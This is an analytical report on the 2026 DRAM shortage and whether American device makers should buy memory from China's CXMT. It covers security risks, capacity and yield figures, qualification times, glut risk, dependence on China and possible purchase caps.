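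Fortune's *China says U.S. chipmaker Micron’s products pose ‘significant security risks’* (2023) reported that Micron stood by the security of its products. The US Commerce Department said China's claims had "no basis in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023). In the report carried by AJOT, Holden Triplett, a former FBI counterintelligence official in Beijing, called the decision retaliation for American export controls. The analyst Paul Triolo also thought China had singled out Micron to make a political statement, according to Weerasekara and Lin (2023). China's foreign ministry replied that the review followed the law and did not target any country, Fortune (2023) reported.

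China did not order anyone to remove Micron chips already in use, as McKay (2023) pointed out. That would be odd if the regulator had found a dangerous flaw. But a company could fail a review even if the regulator found no such flaw. DigiChina (2023), a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, cites the law professor Hong Yanqing, who noted that the rules also count political disruption of supply as a security risk. China may have worried more about the US government cutting off Micron's chips than about spying.

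The episode is awkward for American opponents of CXMT, because they have no public evidence of tampering either. By contrast, American and British authorities published extensive findings about Huawei's security problems, as The Stack noted. The US ban on federal purchases of CXMT's chips is easier to defend than China's ruling, because it is a precaution and does not depend on a claim that someone has found a flaw. Still, the two governments set similar limits, restricting each other's memory chips in sensitive systems but not in ordinary consumer products.

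### Phones, servers and weapons

An ordinary phone is a poor target for an attack through its DRAM. The chipmaker doesn't know who will buy a given phone, and a spy interested in one person could attack that person's apps or accounts instead. A mass failure of phones would cause real disruption, but probably less than a failure of the networks they use. However, the phone of a minister or general may be worth an expensive attack.

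Servers give a spy more opportunity because cloud companies rent space on the same machine to many customers, and an attacker can run software there by becoming one of them. That would provide some of the capabilities a tampered DRAM chip lacks. But servers also have the best defences, with error correction and often encryption, and cloud companies can watch for unusual failures across thousands of machines. Buying memory from several suppliers would limit the damage from sabotage, as long as a cloud company didn't run every copy of a service on machines with the same chips.

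Spying through a weapon's memory would usually be difficult, since outsiders can't run software on the weapon and it may have no regular network connection. Memory failure is the greater danger, because a missile has only one chance to work and nobody can replace its memory in flight. To cause a failure, an attacker would still need a trigger that reached the chip, but in a war even a small chance of success could be worth the effort. Armed forces also buy far fewer chips than phone makers do, so buying more expensive memory from a trusted supplier adds relatively little to their costs.

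## How much Chinese chips would ease the shortage

CXMT could help some American device makers in 2027, but it has too few uncommitted chips to ease the overall shortage much, so American orders would mostly change which companies can't get enough chips.

### CXMT's output

Memory makers measure capacity in wafers, the silicon discs on which they print chips. TechSpot's *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers* (2026) reports that CXMT had reached 720,000 wafers per quarter, or 240,000 a month, by the end of 2025. It also cites a forecast by the firm Citrini Research of 350,000 to 375,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. The 720,000 figure is about twice the forecast because it covers three months, and misreading it as monthly output would make CXMT appear as large as Samsung.

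Other estimates are consistent with this growth. In a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) put CXMT's capacity at about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expect 350,000 a year later. ChinaTalk used a figure of 300,000 in the spring. The table gives the SemiAnalysis estimates for all four large makers, in wafers per month.

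| Maker | Capacity at end of 2026 | Added during 2026 | Added during 2027 | Added during 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 720,000 | 15,000 | 50,000 | 110,000 |
| SK Hynix | 595,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Micron | 385,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 115,000 |
| CXMT | 350,000 | 85,000 | 70,000 | 80,000 |

CXMT accounts for almost half of the capacity that the four companies are adding in 2026, but only a fifth of what they plan to add in 2028. Its growth already helps American chip buyers, even if none of them buys from CXMT, because Chinese phone makers that buy its chips need fewer from Samsung.

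American orders probably couldn't make CXMT grow much faster. Citrini and ChinaTalk both say a lack of advanced chipmaking machines holds the company back more than a lack of money. CXMT has warned investors that further foreign restrictions could disrupt its supply chain and production, according to Reuters.

### Manufacturing generation and yield

CXMT has nearly as many wafers as Micron, but it gets less memory from each one. DRAM makers call their recent manufacturing generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, and each fits more memory into the same area than the one before. Wang and colleagues expected CXMT to make most of its 2026 output on its fourth-generation process, G4, which they consider equivalent to 1z. The three established makers are already refining 1c, three generations later.

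One reason for the gap is that CXMT can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Zuhair reports in *Can Chinese Memory Save Us From the Ongoing RAM Shortages?* that CXMT's chips are 40 to 50 percent larger than SK Hynix's for the same amount of memory. At that size, a wafer would hold about 30 percent fewer chips. This roughly matches SemiAnalysis's forecast that in 2027 CXMT will have about 17 percent of the world's DRAM capacity but ship only 12 percent of the bits.

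CXMT probably also has a lower yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Wang and colleagues suspect that G4's yield is still below the 85 to 90 percent normal for a mature 1z process. They infer this partly from CXMT's low profit margins in 2024 and 2025, but this evidence is weak because the low margins could have had other causes.

The next generation, G5, could narrow the gap. CXMT announced on September 20 that G5 had entered mass production and fits at least 50 percent more chips on a wafer than G4 (Nordqvist 2026, *CXMT says its G5 memory platform has entered mass production*). That figure is for "gross dies", which include chips that don't work. If G4 had a yield of 80 percent and G5 started at 60 percent, for example, the number of working chips per wafer would rise by only about 12 percent.

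Li (2026) reports in *CXMT closes in on DRAM leaders with G5 process breakthrough* that CXMT also claims G5 is comparable to the most advanced processes in mass production. Wang and colleagues had equated G5 with 1a, two generations behind 1c, so the claim looks overstated.

### How many chips American companies could get

CXMT says it is open to customers worldwide, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production at 12,800Mbps* (2026). But its factories are running close to full capacity, and some Chinese customers have long-term contracts. One of the largest of these customers, Alibaba Cloud, also belongs to a group that owns nearly 4 percent of CXMT. CXMT claims about 30 percent of the Chinese market for smartphone memory, according to Caixin Global (2025).

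CXMT earns about 66 percent of its revenue from LPDDR for phones and only 32 percent from DDR for PCs and servers, according to TrendForce. An American laptop maker that needs DDR5 would therefore be competing for the smaller part of CXMT's output. Li (2026) reports in *CXMT sees tight DRAM supply through 2H26* that CXMT also wants to sell more server memory, which could leave less for PCs.

No one has published a figure for how much CXMT could spare, but the SemiAnalysis forecasts can be used to make a rough estimate. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to use 30,000 of its 350,000 monthly wafers for HBM at the end of 2026, leaving 320,000 for conventional DRAM. It expects CXMT to add 70,000 wafers a month during 2027 and use 25,000 of them for HBM, which would increase conventional output by 45,000. If existing customers kept buying as much as they do now, new customers could share at most those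 45,000 wafers a month.

The number of laptops this would supply depends on the size of the chip. The research firm TechInsights took apart a memory kit and measured CXMT's 16-gigabit DDR5 chip at 66.99 square millimetres, according to Li's *CXMT advances to 16nm DRAM production, pushes 15nm development*. About 950 of these chips fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. Assuming 80 percent of them work, a wafer would yield 760 usable chips, enough for 95 laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory each.

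The conventional memory production that CXMT adds in 2027 could supply about 4.3 million laptops a month by the end of the year. American companies would be unlikely to get all of it, because CXMT's Chinese customers want more memory too. A fifth of it would be enough for about 855,000 laptops a month, which could matter a great deal to one or two PC makers.

It would matter much less to the market. The full 45,000 wafers would provide about 1.5 percent of the world's DRAM bits in 2027, while Wang and colleagues expected supply that year to fall short of demand by a low- to mid-teens percentage. Their forecast already includes CXMT's growth, so selling those chips to Americans would not reduce the shortfall. They made the forecast in June, before the recent weakness in PC demand, so the shortfall may turn out smaller.

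ChinaTalk's more optimistic figure of 25 percent comes from comparing CXMT's 240,000 conventional wafers a month with the three established makers' 957,000, as if CXMT's chips were new to the market. On the same assumption, ChinaTalk also estimates that access to CXMT could reduce coming price increases by 5 to 15 percent.

### Qualification delays

Before a device maker can use a new supplier's chip in its products, it must check that the chip suits the design, then test samples for speed, heat and reliability, and finally try them in complete devices. The supplier may have to fix problems during this process. Zuhair quotes a Korean professor, Shim of Dong-A University, who doubts that CXMT has enough experience solving technical defects with customers.

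The Biggish's *Dell, HP testing Chinese DRAM as chip shortage pushes prices into 2027* says qualification takes about six months for PCs. The Biggish is a minor site relaying *Nikkei Asia*, but HP's tests of CXMT's chips support the figure, as they reportedly ran from February to about early August. That also weakens Shim's objection, at least for laptops.

Carmakers and makers of industrial equipment need longer than laptop makers to switch to CXMT's chips. Their products have to work for many years, often in heat, cold and vibration, and changing one chip can mean testing a whole control unit again. CSIS says this locks carmakers into their existing Western suppliers, but it doesn't say how long a switch typically takes. A laptop maker that started in January 2027 could ship in July 2027. If a carmaker started at the same time and needed two years, it could not use the chips until 2029,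 by which time the established makers should have opened most of their new factories.

Companies that have already qualified a CXMT chip can move faster, but only with that chip. As CXMT moves production to G5, these companies will probably have to test the new versions, though the second round of testing should be easier than the first.

### What a discount would save

Suppose that DRAM makes up 30 percent of a device's input costs, the top of the range that CSIS gives, and that CXMT charges 15 percent less than its rivals. This is an illustration, and it ignores the cost of qualification. Replacing all of the DRAM would cut input costs by 4.5 percent (30 percent of 15 percent). A company that replaced only a fifth of its DRAM would save 0.9 percent. The savings shrink quickly if the discount is smaller:

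| CXMT's discount | Saving if CXMT supplies all the DRAM | Saving if CXMT supplies a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 4.5 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 10 percent | 3.0 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 5 percent | 1.5 percent | 0.3 percent |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row is closest to what buyers faced in the second half of 2026. Wang and colleagues put CXMT's average DRAM price in the first quarter at only 5 to 10 percent below its rivals'. They expected the gap to widen slightly during the year, mainly because the established makers were selling more expensive server memory, not because CXMT was charging less for the same product. By August, buyers reported no discount, and CXMT has no reason to offer one while it can sell everything it makes.

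Having enough chips can matter more than their price because a laptop without memory can't be sold. Suppose a company plans to build 100,000 laptops, each with $150 of DRAM, and expects to earn $100 on each, but has enough memory for only 90,000. If it bought the missing chips from CXMT at 15 percent more than it usually pays, the extra $22.50 per laptop would still leave it earning $77.50 on each of the 10,000 additional laptops, or $775,000 in total. A 15 percent discount on a fifth of all its DRAM, which is no longer available, would have saved it $450,000.

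Tom's Hardware similarly argues that companies might accept the political risks because a lack of chips for new products could do more damage in the short term. That is a stronger reason to buy from CXMT than price, but it applies only to a company that can get chips from CXMT and can't get them elsewhere.

### Other ways to get more memory

#### New factories

The established makers are building far more capacity than CXMT could offer American buyers. SemiAnalysis forecasts that they will add capacity for 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 315,000 in 2028. But Micron's and SK Hynix's new plants will ease the shortage in 2027 at the earliest, and the largest projects won't help until about 2028. A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to start production, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*.

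Some of the announced projects won't add any DRAM wafers. Samsung is spending about $34 billion on a plant at Onyang in South Korea, which should open in June 2028. Castellano (2026), in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks*, points out that the plant will mainly stack and package chips made elsewhere. It could reduce the supply of conventional DRAM if it allowed Samsung to turn more of its existing wafers into HBM.

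#### Moving capacity back from HBM

The fastest way to make more conventional DRAM would be to make less HBM. HBM takes three times as much wafer area per bit as conventional DRAM, according to TechInsights' *The DRAM Supply Gap That Years of Spending Cannot Close*. Device makers would therefore gain about three times as much memory as AI companies lost.

The three established makers together have capacity for about 1.7 million wafers a month. If they moved less than 3 percent of that from HBM to conventional DRAM, they would add as many wafers as CXMT's entire 2027 growth in conventional DRAM, and more bits. Customers would already have qualified most of the chips.

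The makers have some reason to switch from HBM to conventional DRAM, which currently earns higher margins. But they have contracts to fulfil and expensive stacking machines to keep busy, and they expect demand from AI companies to be steadier than demand for laptops. Wang and colleagues also expect HBM prices to rise significantly in 2027, which would weaken the incentive to switch. Even if the makers did switch, AI data centres might buy much of the extra conventional DRAM for their servers.

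#### Converting other factories

The memory makers could also convert other companies' chip factories, as CSIS suggests. This would save the time it takes to construct a building, but a processor factory lacks some of the machines needed to make DRAM cells, and customers would have to test and approve its chips. CXMT's history shows how hard it is to start from scratch. It began in 2016, later licensed patents from the failed German maker Qimonda, and first made an annual profit in 2025. A factory using Micron's or Samsung's existing process should take much less time to get going than CXMT did, but probably still too long to help in 2027.

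#### Government allocation

Officials could instead press memory manufacturers to reserve more chips for device makers. Data centres use roughly 70 percent of the world's memory, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*. Redirecting about 2 percent of what they buy would give device makers as much extra memory as all of CXMT's growth in conventional memory output in 2027.

A single AI company could make a difference of that size. OpenAI reportedly secured agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month, more than two and a half times CXMT's expected output at the end of 2026. Giving up 5 percent of that maximum would release 45,000 wafers a month, though OpenAI has no obvious reason to do so voluntarily.

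The trade group SEMI says memory makers already set aside supply for critical industries. It also suggests tax credits to offset the higher cost of electronics for consumers. These would help some households, but they would increase demand without adding to the supply of chips, so part of the money would probably go to the memory makers. SEMI also proposes easing environmental permitting, which could speed up new factories but would do little for a company that needs memory in 2027.

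#### Longer contracts

ChinaTalk suggests that device makers such as Apple could also promise to buy conventional DRAM for several years, which would make the established memory makers more willing to build capacity for it. Some memory makers already offer five-year contracts. These commitments would shift more of the risk to customers, and ChinaTalk warns that some customers might collapse if demand for their own products fell and they still had to pay for the memory.

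### The risk of a later glut

A shortage can lead to a surplus if it encourages every chipmaker to add capacity. *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell's CSIS paper published on September 17, links the two problems. It describes how AI companies' demand for HBM has created shortages across industries, and it also raises the risk of overcapacity and questions about investment and the resilience of American supply chains.

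Forecasts of new capacity give Howell's concern some support. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* (2026) forecasts that DRAM capacity will grow by 50 percent between 2026 and 2028, with the new supply arriving more than six months earlier than the firm had thought. The SemiAnalysis figures imply an increase of about 46 percent from the end of 2025 to the end of 2028. Castellano expects much of the new capacity to arrive in 2028 and 2029 and sees a danger of excess supply if growth in demand for HBM slows. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that investors had started to worry about this by July, when a rally in memory companies' shares stalled.

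Neither research firm expects a glut soon. Counterpoint thinks long-term agreements make a gradual fall in prices unlikely before about March 2028, and SemiAnalysis expects the DRAM shortage to last, potentially through 2028. Both forecasts depend on AI companies continuing to increase their spending, which is harder to predict than when a factory will open.

CXMT's chips would therefore be most useful to American companies from now until some time in 2028. HP, Asus and Acer can already use them, and a PC maker that starts qualification in early 2027 would still have perhaps a year to benefit. Most carmakers would probably miss this period. CXMT takes orders only for the current quarter, so its customers can't count on future supply, but they also avoid the main danger of a five-year contract, which is having to pay shortage prices after the shortage ends.

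## Whether purchases would create dependence on China

American orders would do little to help CXMT expand, because the company already has plenty of money and enough customers at home. A greater danger is that an American company comes to rely on CXMT's chips for a product and can't replace them quickly.

Semafor's *China's rising memory chip sector creates dilemma for US tech firms* reports that experts fear the US could become "dependent on China for a vital product". That would take several steps. Orders from companies such as Apple would bring CXMT revenue and persuade other buyers that its chips are good. CXMT would use the money to expand, and the resulting glut of DRAM would lower prices and drive out rivals that lack state support. Beijing could then withhold memory from customers who had no other supplier.

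### Where CXMT's money comes from

State investors paid for much of CXMT's early growth. They included Hefei's state investment companies and the second phase of China's national chip fund, according to 腾讯科技's *中国存储穿越被围堵的10年*, a history of the Chinese memory industry. Public bodies still own a large part of CXMT. China Money Network's *Chinese Province Sees $248 Billion Windfall from CXMT Listing* (2026) puts the stake held by entities in Anhui, Hefei's province, at about 40 percent, worth about 1.3 trillion yuan after the first day of trading.

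CXMT raised 57.92 billion yuan ($8.6 billion) in its July 2026 share sale, according to *CXMT becomes China's most valuable A-share company after $8.6 billion IPO* (Li, 2026). That was nearly twice what it had earmarked for its investment projects, according to *China's CXMT valued at US$85 billion in record Shanghai IPO* (Liu, 2026). CXMT plans to spend the money on its G5 process, HBM3 and more capacity. *中 CXMT, 3분기 매출 600%대 급증 전망…최대 4000억 자사주 매입* (곽, 2026) gives a higher figure for the sale, up to 66.61 billion yuan. That figure is almost exactly 15 percent higher, probably because it includes an option to sell extra shares, which is commonly that size.

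Profits from the shortage now bring CXMT more than twice as much money as its share sale did. The company expected to earn 131 to 132.5 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, after losing 5.3 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *China's CXMT swings to profit as AI demand fuels memory chip price* (2026). In October its chairman, Zhu Yiming, proposed that CXMT spend 1 to 2 billion yuan buying back its own shares. The profits have made CXMT's need for outside capital much less pressing since the listing, which ChinaTalk treats as a sign that the company needs billions.

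CXMT has three factories, each able to process about 100,000 wafers a month. With planned plants in Shanghai, Hefei and elsewhere, its total capacity could exceed 600,000, according to China Money Network's *CXMT Plans Second Memory-Chip Plant in Beijing Amid Expansion Drive* (2026). CXMT is profitable but is seeking public money for this expansion. *CXMT reportedly weighs second Beijing DRAM fab as Chinese cities compete* (Chen, 2026) describes early financing talks with entities backed by Beijing's city government. City governments that want a factory have little reason to consider global demand, so local support could continue even during a glut.

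### What American orders would add

If American companies bought a fifth of the conventional output that CXMT is likely to add in 2027, they would take about 9,000 wafers a month, or 2.6 percent of its expected capacity at the end of 2026. If those chips would otherwise have gone to Chinese customers, Americans paid 10 percent more and every wafer otherwise earned the same, CXMT's third-quarter revenue of 118.7 billion yuan would have been about 0.3 billion yuan higher. After the shortage, the same orders could keep otherwise idle machines running.

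Even if US companies refused to buy from CXMT, their spending would still help it. When Amazon and Microsoft bid up the price of Samsung's server memory, CXMT can charge its Chinese customers more.

CXMT also has room to grow at home. 腾讯科技 cites estimates that Chinese companies buy more than 30 percent of the world's memory, and calculates that CXMT can meet only about 26 percent of the country's demand for DRAM. In principle, CXMT could more than triple its sales without adding any foreign customers. Korean and American chipmakers would then have to sell the chips it replaced in China elsewhere. An American ban on CXMT's memory would therefore not protect Micron from a glut that began in China.

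American customers could give CXMT expertise as well as money. ChinaTalk expects Apple's engineers to help the company make its chips more consistent and better at handling heat, and some of that knowledge could carry over to HBM. But export rules limit the technical data Apple could share, and Chinese phone makers already give CXMT similar help.

### Why gluts drive memory makers out

A memory maker spends billions on a factory before it sells a chip. Once the factory is open, the company usually loses less by running it than by closing it, as long as chip prices cover materials, power and wages. Each maker therefore keeps producing in a slump, even at prices that will never pay for the building and machines. Factories begun during a boom also keep opening after demand has fallen. Because DRAM follows common standards, customers can move to the cheapest qualified supplier.

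Samsung used slumps to weaken its competitors. According to 腾讯科技, it expanded and cut prices in the downturns of 1998 and 2008 while rivals reduced production, and income from the group's phones, screens and appliances helped it bear the losses. Qimonda, which depended on DRAM, went bankrupt in 2009. Elpida failed in 2012, in what Akhter calls the largest manufacturing bankruptcy of postwar Japan, and Micron bought it.

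CXMT resembles the failed companies in one respect, since it depends on DRAM and has higher costs than its rivals. If the established makers spend $1.00 to make a given amount of memory and CXMT spends $1.25, then at a price of $1.10 they earn 10 cents and CXMT loses 15. Tencent Technology (腾讯科技) warns that the established makers could use the next slump against CXMT, as Samsung did against Qimonda.

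Kwon Seok-joon, a chemical engineering professor at South Korea's Sungkyunkwan University, thinks that would no longer work. He told a seminar in September that weaker companies used to run out of cash within a few quarters, but Chinese makers can now draw on government and private money. CXMT might not even need state money at first. Its profit for the first nine months of 2026 is about 16 times its $1.2 billion loss in 2024, although it will spend much of that profit on new plants and, as a larger company, could now lose more in a year.

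The established makers have cash too. Samsung's operating profit in the third quarter was about four times CXMT's profit for nine months. Micron is more exposed, because it is the smallest of the three and has promised to build expensive American factories, but it is also earning record profits. None of them looks as weak as Qimonda did. They also have a reason to keep making conventional DRAM when it earns little, since ChinaTalk notes that producing it in volume helps them perfect the processes they later use for HBM. A glut would probably cut their profits and delay new factories before it drove any of them out of the market.

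### CXMT's target of 30 percent

CXMT aims for 30 percent of the DRAM market by 2030, with a sixth large plant (Shilov, 2026, *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*). Its known plans don't seem large enough to reach that share. Based on SemiAnalysis's forecasts, the three established makers will have capacity for about 2.2 million wafers a month at the end of 2028. Even if they then stopped expanding and CXMT reached 600,000 wafers a month by 2030, it would have only 21 percent of the four companies' capacity. It would need about 950,000 to have 30 percent, and more to supply 30 percent of the bits, because it gets less memory from each wafer than they do.

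Counterpoint expects much slower growth. It forecasts that CXMT will ship 11 percent of the world's DRAM bits in 2028, and thinks CXMT's capacity could double by 2030 and triple by 2035. If that is right, CXMT will be an important supplier in 2030, but most buyers will still have alternatives.

### The comparison with solar panels

Solar panels are the obvious precedent for the fear of Chinese competition. Chinese manufacturers, helped by cheap loans and local governments, kept building factories through oversupply. Prices collapsed, many American and European makers closed, and China now makes more than four-fifths of the world's panels. Like solar panels, conventional DRAM is a standard product that customers buy largely on price, and Chinese cities are again competing to host the factories.

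But early Chinese solar panel makers relied far more on foreign orders. They exported most of what they made, much of it to European countries that subsidized solar power, while CXMT became the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker with almost no foreign sales. Solar companies could also buy production equipment from Western suppliers, whereas export controls keep CXMT from buying some of the machines it needs. ChinaTalk rejects the comparison mainly for this reason, and describes the memory business as "a race to the next node [manufacturing generation] that China will lose". That prediction depends on the controls continuing to work.

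The comparison with solar may fit older kinds of chips better. According to evidence published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, China has open access to the tools for making "foundational" chips, the simpler parts that every industry uses, and subsidized Chinese firms are likely to win market share in the most standardized of them. CXMT could gain share in older DRAM in the same way, particularly as the established makers move on to newer products.

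### How Beijing has used supplies as pressure

China has withheld ordinary chips as well as rare earths. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, and Beijing responded by blocking exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in China. These chips are simple and cheap, but carmakers use them in large numbers, and Honda cut production in North America within weeks. China began allowing exports again in November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met. MERICS cites the episode to warn European buyers of Chinese memory how quickly supplies can fail.

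Nexperia's customers had trouble because they couldn't approve replacement parts fast enough. A company could therefore be vulnerable to CXMT despite CXMT's small share of the world market. If a carmaker had qualified only CXMT's chip for a control unit, a cut-off could stop the production line. A PC maker that had qualified both CXMT's and Samsung's chips for the same laptop would lose only part of its supply.

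The effect on the whole market would be smaller if Beijing blocked sales only to Americans. CXMT would sell those chips to Chinese companies, which would then need fewer from Samsung and SK Hynix. American buyers could buy those Korean chips instead, after some delay and perhaps at a higher price. To reduce the world's supply, Beijing would have to make CXMT produce less, and Chinese phone makers would be among the first to suffer.

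American buyers could also lose supplies without a political dispute. TechRadar's *SSD expert shares some worrying truths about Chinese chip makers* suggests that the Chinese government's stance gives domestic memory buyers some protection in a shortage. Foreign customers might therefore lose supplies first.

### Memory for Chinese AI processors

Conventional DRAM already earns CXMT enough to pay for its work on HBM. Reuters' *Exclusive-China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that the company has sent samples of HBM3E, which is more advanced than HBM3, to several Chinese AI chip designers, and that in late October it expected to start limited production within two months. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that CXMT had already begun making HBM3E in small quantities, though this may refer to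 the samples.

Only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E chips met their specifications, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix, so CXMT has to make about four chips for every one it can sell. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests.

CXMT is going ahead because Chinese AI-chip makers can't get enough HBM. Because of US export controls, they have increasingly turned to unofficial channels, where the memory can cost several times more. Huawei, Cambricon and two other companies have raised their AI-chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs have made it harder to increase production.

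That decision weakens ChinaTalk's argument that American orders for conventional DRAM might tempt CXMT away from HBM. CXMT is starting production well below the 60 percent yield at which ChinaTalk thinks HBM becomes more profitable, though the two yields may measure different stages of manufacturing.

It also weakens the opposite argument, that American orders would pay for Chinese HBM. CXMT can already afford to throw away most of the HBM it makes. It needs better machines and more manufacturing experience, and a small increase in revenue would do little to provide either.

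The limits on chipmaking machines apply no matter who buys CXMT's memory. According to 腾讯科技, American companies supply more than 60 percent of the world's machines for etching chips and depositing thin layers on them, and Chinese makers can't yet match the best of these. But these limits haven't stopped CXMT from expanding. Chinese machines make up 40 to 50 percent of its equipment, and Wu Zihao, a consultant who used to build factories for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, says CXMT doesn't yet need EUV lithography. Micron made its 1b generation without EUV. The EUV ban should hold CXMT back more as it tries to move beyond that generation, and ChinaTalk doesn't expect China to have its own EUV machines before 2030.

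CXMT may also try to avoid the HBM problem. In *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions*, Sohail (2026) relays a Korean report that the company is turning to custom three-dimensional memory. Nobody knows yet whether this memory can match HBM in AI systems, or what it would cost to make in volume.

### Making limits on purchases hold

Defenders of the purchases answer that the US could cap them, end them after the shortage and keep CXMT as one supplier among several. Current law doesn't cap what private companies buy, so Congress would have to pass a cap, or the government could make one a condition of an assurance like the one Apple wanted.

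A cap on a company's total purchases wouldn't be enough, because a PC maker could buy 20 percent of its memory from CXMT and still depend on it entirely for one laptop model. The rule would work better if it applied to each product and required a second qualified supplier. MERICS similarly advises European companies to keep Western chips certified and in regular use, and to build up stocks.

The stockpiles wouldn't have to be very large. If a company got a fifth of its memory from CXMT and needed six months to qualify a replacement, a stockpile equal to about five weeks of its total memory use would cover the gap. Building that stockpile now would make the shortage worse, so most companies should wait until prices fall, unless they already rely on CXMT.

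A time limit would be harder to keep. ChinaTalk concedes that companies may want to stay with CXMT after the work of qualifying it. They would probably be most reluctant to leave in a glut, when CXMT might offer very low prices and its rivals would most need the orders. The government could reduce this problem by announcing an end date before anyone started buying, so that companies knew how long they had to recover the cost of qualification. If Congress wrote the date into law, extending it would require a new vote.

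A long-term supply agreement could also commit an American company to CXMT after the shortage ended. CXMT has signed such agreements with several major customers, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026).

Keeping CXMT as one supplier among several also requires the others to survive a slump. Caps on Chinese memory can't ensure that, because CXMT could still take business from them in China. Device makers could help by signing contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix or Micron that continue after the shortage. The device makers would sometimes pay more than the market price, but their suppliers would have some guaranteed income when prices were low.
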